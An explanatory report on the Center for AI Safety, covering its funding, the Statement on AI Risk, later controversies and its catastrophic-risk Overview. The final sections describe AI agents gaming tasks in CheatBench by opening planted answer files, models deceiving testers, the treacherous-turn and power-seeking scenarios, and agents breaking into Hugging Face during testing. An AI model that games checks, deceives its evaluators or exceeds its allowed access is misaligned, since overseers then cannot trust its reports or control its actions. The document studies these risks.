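# Center for AI Safety publications, from the Statement on AI Risk to its textbook

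## What is the Center for AI Safety, and what has it published?

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, pronounced "case") is a San Francisco nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale dangers from artificial intelligence. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, and Oliver Zhang founded it in 2022, and Hendrycks still directs it. CAIS is best known for the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence published in May 2023 and signed by hundreds of AI scientists, company leaders and other public figures. It says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no argument for this, but CAIS produced longer works before and after it that do: a course for machine learning students, a paper surveying the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and a textbook.

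### Hendrycks before CAIS

Hendrycks was known in machine learning before he became known in AI safety. In 2016, two years before he finished his bachelor's degree at the University of Chicago, he and Kevin Gimpel introduced the Gaussian error linear unit, or GELU. It is an activation function, which an artificial neuron applies to its total input before passing the result on. The formula is GELU(x) = x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from the standard bell curve falls below x. Large positive inputs go through almost unchanged, large negative ones shrink nearly to zero, and the transition is smooth. The language models BERT and GPT-3 both use GELU, according to the World Economic Forum's short profile *Dan Hendrycks*.

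Much of his other early work was on how models fail. He developed a baseline method for out-of-distribution detection, which identifies inputs unlike the data a model learned from, and helped build ImageNet-C, which tests how well image classifiers handle blurred or otherwise damaged pictures. He also helped create MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) and MATH (competition problems), which became common tests for language models. He completed his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2022, the year CAIS began.

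### Research, field-building and advocacy

The Center for AI Safety says its mission is to reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI by doing safety research, building a research field, and advocating for safety standards.

CAIS does both technical research (tests of AI systems and methods for making them safer) and conceptual research that draws on disciplines outside computer science. It has an unusual rule, stated in the Center for AI Safety's *Research Projects*, against pursuing work that makes a model safer only by making it more capable in general. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, so almost any progress in AI could pass for safety work while also bringing dangerous abilities closer. The rule is harder to apply to measurement. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions for language models that Hendrycks created with the data company Scale AI, lets outsiders see how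 fast AI is improving but also gives developers a target.

Field-building means bringing more people into AI safety research through courses, fellowships and computing resources. CAIS runs a computer cluster for safety researchers, has paid philosophers to work on conceptual problems in the field, and offers a three-month fellowship on how advanced AI affects society and its institutions.

Advocacy is the easiest part of CAIS's work to misattribute, because two legal entities carry the CAIS name. CAIS itself is a 501(c)(3) organization, according to its donor information in *Help us mitigate AI risks*. Gifts to it are tax-deductible, and in exchange US law limits how much it may lobby. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is a separate 501(c)(4) organization, which may lobby far more freely. Gorrell (2024), in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, quoted the fund's senior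 policy counsel as saying that it exists "partially" because California state senator Scott Wiener had contacted the group, which wanted a vehicle for more direct policy work. The fund is small compared with CAIS, with 2023 revenue of $718,870 according to Cause IQ, which compiles nonprofits' tax filings.

The Action Fund co-sponsored Wiener's bill SB 1047, which would have set safety standards for developers of the most advanced AI. In California, a sponsor can be an outside group that helps draft a bill and campaigns for it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Commentators often credit CAIS itself. For example, the Astral Codex Ten post *SB 1047 our side of the story* lists CAIS as a co-sponsor alongside Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action. This is legally incorrect but understandable, since Hendrycks had a large part in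 drafting the bill.

In June 2026 CAIS added a third body, the Frontier Security Institute in Washington. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), describes the institute's task as linking AI developers with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress.

### The vocabulary

*Societal-scale risk* is CAIS's term for a danger that could harm whole societies, such as a pandemic or nuclear war. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of very large-scale harm, up to and including human extinction. *Extinction risk* is the risk that humanity dies out. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend.

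"Societal-scale risk" classifies dangers by the size of the damage, whatever the cause. For example, a terrorist group could misuse an AI model to design a virus. A company could accidentally leak a model with expert knowledge of pathogens through careless security. Or an AI system that had escaped human control could release a virus in pursuit of its own goals. Health officials would face much the same epidemic in each case, and some of the same defenses, such as vaccines and controls on DNA synthesis, would help. CAIS can therefore treat misuse, accidents and loss of control as one subject.

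"Alignment" could not serve as that heading. A perfectly aligned model in the hands of the terrorist group does what the group wants.

CAIS writes about many kinds of danger, and evidence for one does not carry over to another. For example, showing that a chatbot can help someone write malware provides little evidence about whether an AI system would ever seek power for itself, so a person may reasonably accept the first worry and doubt the second.

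Other organizations describe the same work differently. Open Philanthropy, for years the largest recorded funder of CAIS, wrote of "catastrophic and existential risks". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin for humanity's prospects. The Action Fund, which addresses American lawmakers, refers to national security threats and maintaining US leadership in AI.

### Four publications for four audiences

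CAIS started with material for specialists. *Intro to ML Safety* (2022) is an online course meant to prepare students who already know some machine learning for safety research.

The Statement on AI Risk followed in May 2023. It was meant to show the public and politicians how many leading figures in AI took the danger of extinction seriously. Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* a month later. This long paper gives policymakers and general readers the reasoning that the one-sentence statement left out, and sorts the dangers into malicious use, AI races, organizational failures and rogue AIs.

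Hendrycks developed the textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), from his earlier teaching material. He wrote it for students of any discipline, including law and economics students with no programming background.

CAIS now publishes much more often. Its AI Safety Newsletter reached its 81st issue in September 2026 with *AISN #81*, in which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report on an Anthropic researcher who had resigned over fears of extinction. The newsletter carries the line "No technical background required." The magazine AI Frontiers, which CAIS counts among its flagship platforms, publishes outside authors on subjects from encryption to liability insurance, as well as polemics by its own director. The conceptual papers include *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), which Hendrycks wrote with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then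 head of Scale AI. They also include *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), on what would count as artificial general intelligence, and *AI Deterrence by Betrayal* (May 2026). Among the technical papers, the *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) measures how much remote work AI can automate, *AI Wellbeing* (April 2026) deals with functional counterparts of pleasure and pain in AI systems, and *CheatBench* (September 2026) measures how often AI agents game their targets instead of doing the task. In June, CAIS also hired a former Robinhood and Meta executive as head of public engagement to bring this research to people outside the technical community (Center for AI Safety, 2026).

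### Who has paid for it

The center's early funding came largely from two sources. One was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its first large grant, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*, was $5,160,000 in November 2022. It later gave $4,025,729 in 2023 for general support, $1,433,000 for the philosophy fellowship and for research prizes at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, and $1,866,559 in October 2023 as an "exit grant." These grants total about $12.5 million.

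The other source was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to CAIS that year, according to a court motion described in Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). While investigating where its assets had gone, the company asked the court for a subpoena to learn more about the payments.

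Later funding is more spread out and harder to trace. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a compilation of US tax filings, lists $9.2 million from Good Ventures in 2023. Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, not a new donor, and the sum exactly matches the total of Open Philanthropy's two general support grants. For 2024, the compilation lists eight funders, including OpenAI's nonprofit arm, which gave $333,333 for safety research.

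Those eight gave about $2.3 million in total. CAIS took in $10.2 million in 2024, according to Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, another summary of tax filings, so most of that year's income has no named source on Grantable's list. Impala also reports that no single funder supplied half or more of the income. The largest 2024 funder on Grantable's list, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, gave $1.05 million, but it manages accounts through which private donors give, and the filings list the foundation instead of the donor.

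### Advisory roles and the question of independence

Until November 2026 Hendrycks also advised AI companies, and his best-known advisory role was at xAI, Elon Musk's company. In 2023 the CAIS newsletter warned that Musk's new company would increase competition among AI developers and leave less time for safety. Hendrycks then wrote to Igor Babuschkin, a senior employee at xAI, to ask how it meant to handle safety, and the exchange led to his becoming its safety adviser. In TIME's 2023 profile *Dan Hendrycks*, he maintained that the warning still stood, but he expected xAI to become a leading company and preferred to be there advising on safety. He took a salary of $1 a year and no equity, to avoid conflicts of interest.

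In November 2024 he became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels data for training AI models. He said the post paid $12 a year, compared with $1 at xAI (Goldman, 2024, *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*). As at xAI, he held no equity. CAIS and Scale AI had already been doing research together, and Wang later co-wrote two of the 2025 papers.

Hendrycks co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for finding security flaws in AI models, while he was working on SB 1047. Gorrell pointed out that in June 2024 the company seemed well placed to sell the kind of auditing data the bill would require. Gray Swan (2024) replied in July that it took no position on the bill, would not become a compliance auditor, and did not design its products to meet the bill's requirements. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his whole stake "to avoid even the appearance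 of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten, a sympathetic source, valued the equity at about $20 million and took the episode as proof of integrity. Giving up the shares removed any profit he could have made from the law, but it could not settle the critics' complaint that he had held the stake in the preceding months while helping to shape the bill.

Hendrycks was a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours before he spoke on a panel at the New York Times's DealBook Summit on November 18, 2026, according to the moderator. *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called on stage for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as the protein-folding model AlphaFold. He explained that he used to favor narrow technical rules, but the companies had blocked them for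 years.

His advisory roles may have restrained him before that. Token salaries address only the financial motive, and an adviser also has access to lose and colleagues to keep on good terms with. His public warning about competition after he joined xAI and his work on a bill that much of the industry fought count against this suspicion. The timing supports it, since he called for a pause on the same day the moderator described him as newly free of the roles. His own explanation, that years of obstruction changed his mind, fits the same facts. The connection between CAIS and the companies continued after his departure. Devin Kim, president of CAIS since June 2026, came from xAI and had earlier worked at Scale AI.

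A critic can also say that CAIS's philanthropic funders paid for a conclusion they already held. Open Philanthropy and the founder of FTX were both prominent backers of effective altruism, a movement in which many people already regarded AI as a leading threat to humanity's survival. Hendrycks, however, has criticized utilitarianism, the philosophy behind much of that movement. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) accused utilitarians at AI companies of being ready to risk human extinction for "a cosmos filled with blissful AIs."

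How much this matters depends on the publication. Readers can test the reasoning in the Overview or the textbook without trusting anyone's motives. The Statement's only support is its signatures, so the standing and interests of the people behind it are a large part of the evidence.

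## What did the Statement on AI Risk say, and how was it received?

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released the *Statement on AI Risk* on May 30, 2023. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." According to a short preface on the statement's web page, CAIS wanted to make it easier to talk about the most severe dangers of AI and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those dangers seriously.

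A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. In early 2023, a researcher who privately feared extinction from AI could easily assume that colleagues would laugh at the idea, while some of those colleagues kept quiet for the same reason. A public list of names helps make such fears common knowledge in a way that private conversations cannot, because every reader knows that others can see it too.

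### The wording

David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, proposed a single-sentence statement. According to CAIS's FAQ, he thought it would draw broader agreement than a letter. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, had published a letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. People who shared the institute's fears could still refuse to sign because they thought a pause would be unenforceable or too short to help. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not sign that letter, but all three signed CAIS's sentence, which contained no specific demands.

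The word "extinction" distinguishes the statement from general worry about AI. "From AI" is much less specific, and covers deliberate misuse as well as loss of control. "A global priority" doesn't specify how high a priority, and the statement doesn't require anyone in particular to act.

In the statement, "alongside" compares how much attention the dangers deserve, not how likely or deadly they are. The Center for AI Safety itself blurred this distinction in the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War," a claim about the size of the risk that the signatories had not made.

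The statement places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which governments prepare for without expecting them in any given year. The comparison is uneven because pandemics have happened many times and nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities, while nobody has seen an AI system cause anything close to extinction. It also sets the worst case for AI beside dangers that vary in severity, since most pandemics would leave survivors.

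The statement doesn't specify a probability of extinction, so someone who puts it at 50 percent can sign, as can someone who puts it at 0.1 percent. Even the lower figure amounts to eight million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. The statement also doesn't specify a date, mechanism or policy.

### Who signed

More than 350 people had signed the statement when it was released, and CAIS later counted more than 700. CAIS verified signatures by email or personal contact, a sensible precaution because the pause letter had briefly carried false signatures, including one for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

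The list opens with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, followed by Hassabis, Altman and Amodei. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, appear further down, along with several professors at Chinese universities and people from outside the field, such as the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the former UN disarmament chief Angela Kane.

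Meta's leaders did not sign the statement, as the Center for AI Safety acknowledged in the release. LeCun, who also did not sign, had long argued that fears of extinction were unfounded. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton and Bengio, who both signed, for their work on neural networks.

### What governments did with it

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, and Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, both responded to the Statement without endorsing its claim about extinction. Sunak shared it online and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this." Jean-Pierre, when asked about it, called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time and said that its risks had to come before its opportunities.

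By early November 2023, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI and Britain had hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. The timing alone is weak evidence that the Statement led to either. Sunak had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei the week before the Statement's release, and his office's account of the meeting already mentioned "existential threats." The governments at Bletchley signed a declaration that warned of catastrophic harm but did not use the word "extinction."

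A speech by Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, is better evidence. In September 2023 she read the whole Statement aloud in her annual address to the European Parliament and called for an international panel on AI like the UN's panel on climate change. The speech shows that the Statement reached a senior politician, but not that it changed European law, since the Commission had proposed its AI Act two years earlier.

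### Present harms

Many critics objected that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions about welfare or policing. In *It's time to talk about the real AI risks* (2023), Tate Ryan-Mosley of MIT Technology Review reported this view from Human Rights Watch and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI. Gebru also objected to hearing such warnings from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies."

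Hendrycks replied that bias, misinformation and cyberattacks were urgent too, and that societies can manage several risks at once: "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'"

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether concern about AI catastrophe reduces concern about immediate harms. In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk raised concern about catastrophe but did not significantly lower concern about immediate harms, which remained much higher.

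This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of concern about AI. However, headlines in an online survey are a weak form of exposure, and the experiments did not measure the limits on lawmakers' time or research funders' money.

They also don't address a narrower complaint about how a company spends its effort. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has argued that Anthropic's safety policy focused from the start on possible future catastrophes and neglected the harm that existing chatbots can do. A company can neglect a problem no matter how much the public worries about it.

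### Marketing and regulatory capture

Altman and other executives were warning about a product they were selling. Two months before the Statement, Brian Merchant had argued in his Los Angeles Times column *Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be* that apocalyptic talk helps AI companies by making their technology sound immensely powerful. Matteo Wong raised the same suspicion about the Statement that June in *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy*, published in The Atlantic.

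The companies might also want regulation that hurts their competitors, which is known as regulatory capture. Critics could point to Altman, who had proposed to the US Senate two weeks before the Statement that the government license powerful AI models. In 2026, the investor David Sacks, who served as Donald Trump's AI adviser, made the same accusation against Amodei, Fortune (2026) reported. Sacks argued that the company was trying to frighten the government into strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, which would rid it of startups and open-source rivals.

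A skeptical reader can allow for such motives by discounting the signatories with a stake in an AI company. That removes some of the best-known names but leaves Bengio, Russell and most of the professors. Hinton had left Google earlier that month to speak freely. The companies' later conduct, such as OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047, also does not fit the capture theory very well.

A simpler suspicion remains, that signing a sentence with no policy in it required nothing further of the executives and made them look responsible whatever they did next.

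### Vagueness

Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan published a reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, on the day the statement was released. They doubted that extinction was the right focus and argued that societies should build institutions that reduce AI's existing risks and can adapt to new ones. They thought a bare warning about extinction was poor guidance because it could equally justify handing control of AI to a few large companies.

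The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the Statement, then learned from the headlines that others read it differently than he did. Two days later, he wrote on his blog that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He thought AI was a danger comparable to pandemics and nuclear war, to be taken seriously without panicking, and had believed that the Statement said so.

CAIS can answer that a sentence short enough for hundreds of people to accept could never also set out a policy, and that its longer publications cover what the statement leaves out. But Schneier's case raises a problem for the aim of creating common knowledge. If a careful reader could sign while rejecting the claim that newspapers drew from the text, the list overstates how much its signatories agreed on, though nobody knows how many others read it as he did.

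### Ideology

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, argued in Salon in June 2023 that many people behind such warnings mean something unusual by "human extinction." Torres and Gebru use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Some adherents hope that humanity will give rise to vast numbers of "posthuman" beings, perhaps living in computers. Torres argued that these adherents would see extinction as tragic mainly because that future would be lost, and that they give comparatively little weight to people alive today.

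This is a fair account of some writers, and CAIS did take much of its early money from funders close to effective altruism, but it is weaker as an objection to the Statement. Someone who has never heard of posthumans has an obvious reason to oppose the death of everyone now living, and it is hard to see McKibben or a group of climate scientists as promoting transhumanism. Hendrycks has since moved closer to Torres's position with his 2026 attack on utilitarians at AI companies.

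### What a survey adds

CAIS listed the people who signed the statement, but a reader cannot tell how many people it asked, how many refused, or how many did not reply. The list shows that concern about extinction was respectable among leading researchers in 2023, but not that it was typical.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. About 15 percent of those contacted responded, or 2,778 people. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance.

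When the researchers asked specifically about extinction or disempowerment through *losing control* of AI, the median doubled to 10 percent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered the two questions, and many probably had no settled number in mind. The survey may also overrepresent people who find the subject interesting, since 85 percent did not respond.

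In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked a newer but much smaller sample of 111 AI experts about the reasons for their views. Seventy-eight percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least worried tended to know least about the basic concepts of AI safety. Learning about the field may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read about it.

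The surveys support a modest version of what the Statement implied, since many AI researchers considered extinction a real possibility but most did not consider it likely. AI has advanced a great deal since the surveys, and researchers' opinions may have changed too.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

CAIS published another short public statement, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. In three sentences, it accuses Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed the Statement on AI Risk, of racing to build AI that improves itself, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for self-serving regulation, while using a reputation for safety to attract investors and staff.

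The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it "joined" a coalition, but six days later Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #86* that CAIS had led the effort. The second account fits the contact addresses on the statement's website. About 430 people had signed by the evening of November 19, according to Frank (2026) in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, and more than 1,000 by November 24.

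The charge of racing concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that CAIS complained that Anthropic warns about this danger while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. Anthropic had already defended its general approach as "a calculated bet," in a passage that Lansing (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front.

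A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 described the same reasoning among its staff. They understood the risks well, he wrote, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful (Fortune, 2026). In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a signatory, left open whether such a bet can be moral, but argued that anyone who makes it must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it (So8res, 2026). Both sides agree that Anthropic is building what it warns about, but disagree about whether its staying in the race makes the outcome safer.

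On the safety pledges, CAIS pointed to Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's development of stronger models to safeguards. Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued in the new policy, which Futurism quotes, that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. CAIS countered in its newsletter piece *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* that looser commitments speed up development, which gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments again. The charge is correct in substance, but "quietly" is unfair because Anthropic published the change with its reasons. In September the company still said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry," as City AM reported in *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

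The record on lobbying is more mixed. Anthropic opposed SB 1047 in its original form, but after amendments Amodei told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The company later endorsed SB 53, a California law that Lansing calls far weaker. In October 2026, a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted leaked to the press. Its head of federal affairs explained that policymakers had wanted to see the company's published proposals as a bill (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). A week later, Mowshowitz judged the draft not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law (2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Anthropic might have acted this way because it wanted weak rules, or because it wanted moderate rules and was willing to compromise.

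Anthropic's broader defense is that it has tried to create "a race to the top on safety," in which AI companies compete on safety. A spokesperson repeated this to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, ten days after the statement appeared, but did not address the individual charges.

At least nine people signed both statements. Besides Hendrycks and McKibben, they include the Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe, the physicist Max Tegmark, the philosopher Peter Railton and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin. The new site does not display Hinton's or Bengio's name. It does list Torres, who had attacked the ideology behind the first statement three years earlier, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible.

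Naming a company changes a signature's value as evidence. In 2023 signatories gave an opinion about priorities, and the AI researchers among them had relevant expertise. In 2026 signatories vouched for specific claims about one company's conduct, on which a Fields Medalist has no special authority. The accusation also gave Anthropic's rivals a new reason to sign, and Hendrycks himself had advised xAI. But criticizing one of the world's most valuable companies by name carries a risk that endorsing a general priority did not. The new coalition could also be broader because signing did not require a belief that AI might cause extinction. Someone who considers that fear absurd can still object to a company gathering power, so adding the 2026 signatures to those of 2023 would not show that more experts now fear extinction.

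## How does the Overview argue that AI could cause a catastrophe?

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers of AI into four categories by cause. In malicious use, someone intends the harm. In an AI race, competition pushes companies or states into risks that none of them wants. Organizational risks are accidents at the organizations that build and run AI. Rogue AIs are systems that pursue their own goals outside human control.

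The Overview considers what could go wrong, as risk managers do, but does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is. It acknowledges that some of its scenarios are likelier than others and that some are incompatible with each other. Each chapter combines documented events, comparisons with other technologies, and invented stories. A story can show only that a path to catastrophe is conceivable, so the case for taking that path seriously depends on the events and on how well the comparisons fit AI.

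### Malicious use

In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to bring about the end of the world, released poison gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. The Overview argues that AI could give such groups the expertise they lack. By its account, about 30,000 people could already create a new pathogen, and AI assistants could multiply that number. It treats the chance of an engineered pandemic as proportional to the number of people able to create a pathogen. Because a pathogen spreads by itself, a single successful attack could kill millions before any defense was ready.

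The Tokyo attack is good evidence that people with apocalyptic motives exist. The proportionality is an assumption, and it holds only if the newcomers are as likely to attempt mass murder as trained biologists are, and if they are held back mainly by a lack of knowledge rather than of materials or laboratory practice. The last step is a hypothetical scenario in which a leaked biology model helps an extremist group that has failed for years.

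The Overview recommends restricting the most dangerous capabilities to vetted users, removing biological knowledge from general-purpose models, and making developers legally liable for harm. It also warns that such measures could go wrong if a government reserved AI for a trusted minority and watched everyone else. That could make a dictatorship permanent, which the Overview also counts as malicious use. It calls for a balance between the dangers of broad access and concentrated control but does not say where that balance lies.

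### AI race

The Overview gives a hypothetical example in which military leaders think that automating their weapons carries a 10 percent chance of human extinction, while holding back carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. Leaders who see defeat as the end of their country could accept the risk of extinction. Their rivals reason the same way, so both sides automate and neither gains much.

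Militaries then come under pressure to remove humans from decisions, because a commander who needs minutes to decide is too slow against an enemy AI that reacts in seconds. If both sides automate retaliation, one false alarm could start a "flash war." The term is modeled on the 2010 Flash Crash, when trading algorithms helped erase a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes.

The chapter's best-known case is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not pass it on. The event shows that warning systems can fail and that human doubt can prevent disaster. No one knows how an AI would have handled the same alarm.

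For companies, the Overview uses the example of the Ford Pinto, which Ford planned to develop in only 25 months while foreign rivals were gaining ground. The car's gas tank could explode in a rear collision, and a jury later held Ford liable. This was too late for the victims, but the courts were still able to act. The argument for a global catastrophe also requires that an AI failure might be too large or too fast for anyone to correct afterward.

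The Overview argues that catastrophe could also come quietly, as companies replace workers with AI to keep up with competitors, people lose the skills to run their own society, and humanity becomes dependent on systems it can no longer switch off. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a failure to stop AI races the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. They propose safety regulation, human control of nuclear launches, verified international agreements, and perhaps a joint public project like the physics laboratory CERN.

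### Organizational risks

The Overview uses the Challenger disaster to argue that catastrophe needs neither malice nor fierce competition. The space race had largely cooled by January 1986, when the shuttle exploded and killed everyone on board. In a complex system, small faults can interact in ways nobody foresaw. AI adds two difficulties. Its builders do not fully understand how it works, and a stolen or leaked model can be copied without limit.

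The Overview's closest AI example is a bug at OpenAI. Researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while training a model to write uplifting text, and overnight it learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. This is direct evidence that a tiny mistake can invert an AI's behavior, though a catastrophe of this kind would require a far more powerful system. Another anecdote in the chapter is less well supported. The Overview repeats a former launch officer's claim that American nuclear missiles once had the unlock code 00000000, but the headline of the article it cites reports the Air Force's denial.

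The Overview recommends that AI companies hire outside "red teams" to attack their systems, appoint a chief risk officer, protect their models against theft by states, and put at least 30 percent of their research scientists on safety. It also says companies should have to show that a training run is safe before it begins.

No single safety measure is reliable, so the Overview recommends the "Swiss cheese" model from safety engineering. Each layer of defense has holes, like a slice of cheese, but a danger gets through only where the holes line up. The Overview gives no figures, but suppose there are four layers and each misses one danger in ten. If the misses are independent, one danger in 10,000 gets past all four (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the same cause defeats every layer at once, as many as one in ten can get through.

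Even a rare shared cause of failure removes most of the benefit of having several layers. If it disables all four layers for one failure in a hundred, at least one in a hundred gets through, which is a hundred times as many as if the layers worked independently. A rushed launch date is one such cause, since it can shorten the red team's tests and weaken the company's security in the same week. Another is an AI that recognizes when people are testing it.

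### Rogue AIs

The Overview calls this part of the subject more speculative than the rest. Its argument starts with proxy gaming, which means scoring well on a measured target while failing at the purpose behind it. In 2016 OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The AI found a spot where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats and caught fire, but it scored more points than it could have by racing.

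Three further mechanisms could turn such failures into a loss of control:

- **Goal drift:** An AI that keeps learning could come to value something that was once only a means to its goal, as some people come to value money for itself.
- **Power-seeking:** Resources and continued operation help with almost any goal. An AI told to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone switches it off.
- **Deception:** An AI could behave well during tests and pursue other goals once it had enough power, which the authors call a "treacherous turn."

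Proxy gaming was well documented by 2023. The evidence for deception was weaker, and included a robot hand that learned to hover between a camera and a ball so that it seemed to be grasping the ball. The argument for goal drift relied mainly on analogies with people and societies, and the treacherous turn was a hypothetical scenario.

The Overview's proposed remedies include keeping AI out of critical infrastructure and away from open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, at least until researchers can show that it is controllable. The Overview also calls for an international off-switch and more research into detecting deception.

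### Cheating agents and the Hugging Face break-in

CAIS returned to proxy gaming in September 2026 with *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026), which gave AI agents difficult tasks in ten categories, including mathematics, protein design and board games. In most categories, the context made clear that the agent should do its own work, but a planted clue led to a way to cheat. For example, an agent had to use visual evidence to work out where a photograph was taken, but the photograph's metadata pointed to a file with the coordinates. The agent was counted as cheating if it tried to read the file, but not if it only noticed the clue.

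Overall scores for nine agents ranged from 11.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for Grok 4.7. In one protein-design test, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's designs, then opened them in its next action. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions cut GPT-6 Astra's score from 47.4 to 2.8 percent, but Gemini 3.8 Flash still scored 58.9 percent.

The Overview predicted that more intelligent systems would be better at gaming their targets. The older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the clues than newer models, and they exploited fewer of those they found. NIST, the US standards agency, also reports that more capable models generally cheated more on deliberately impossible tests. But the trend does not always hold. Claude Opus 5 averaged about 49 percent across nine of the CheatBench categories, while the newer Opus 5.5 averaged about 11 percent.

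The percentages do not measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Several of the tasks could not be completed honestly, such as a jigsaw puzzle whose checker rejected the correct number of pieces. The wording of a task also affects how often agents cheat. In a separate chess test, Phan and colleagues changed one sentence so that the agent no longer had to beat the best chess programs, and GPT-6 Astra's cheating fell from 90 to 15 percent.

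Evidence from outside CAIS supports the same conclusion. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, and all five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When testers asked about it afterward, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

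In July 2026, AI agents compromised research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills with reduced safeguards. Phan and colleagues cite OpenAI's own account of the incident, which lists reward gaming (another name for proxy gaming) as a contributing factor.

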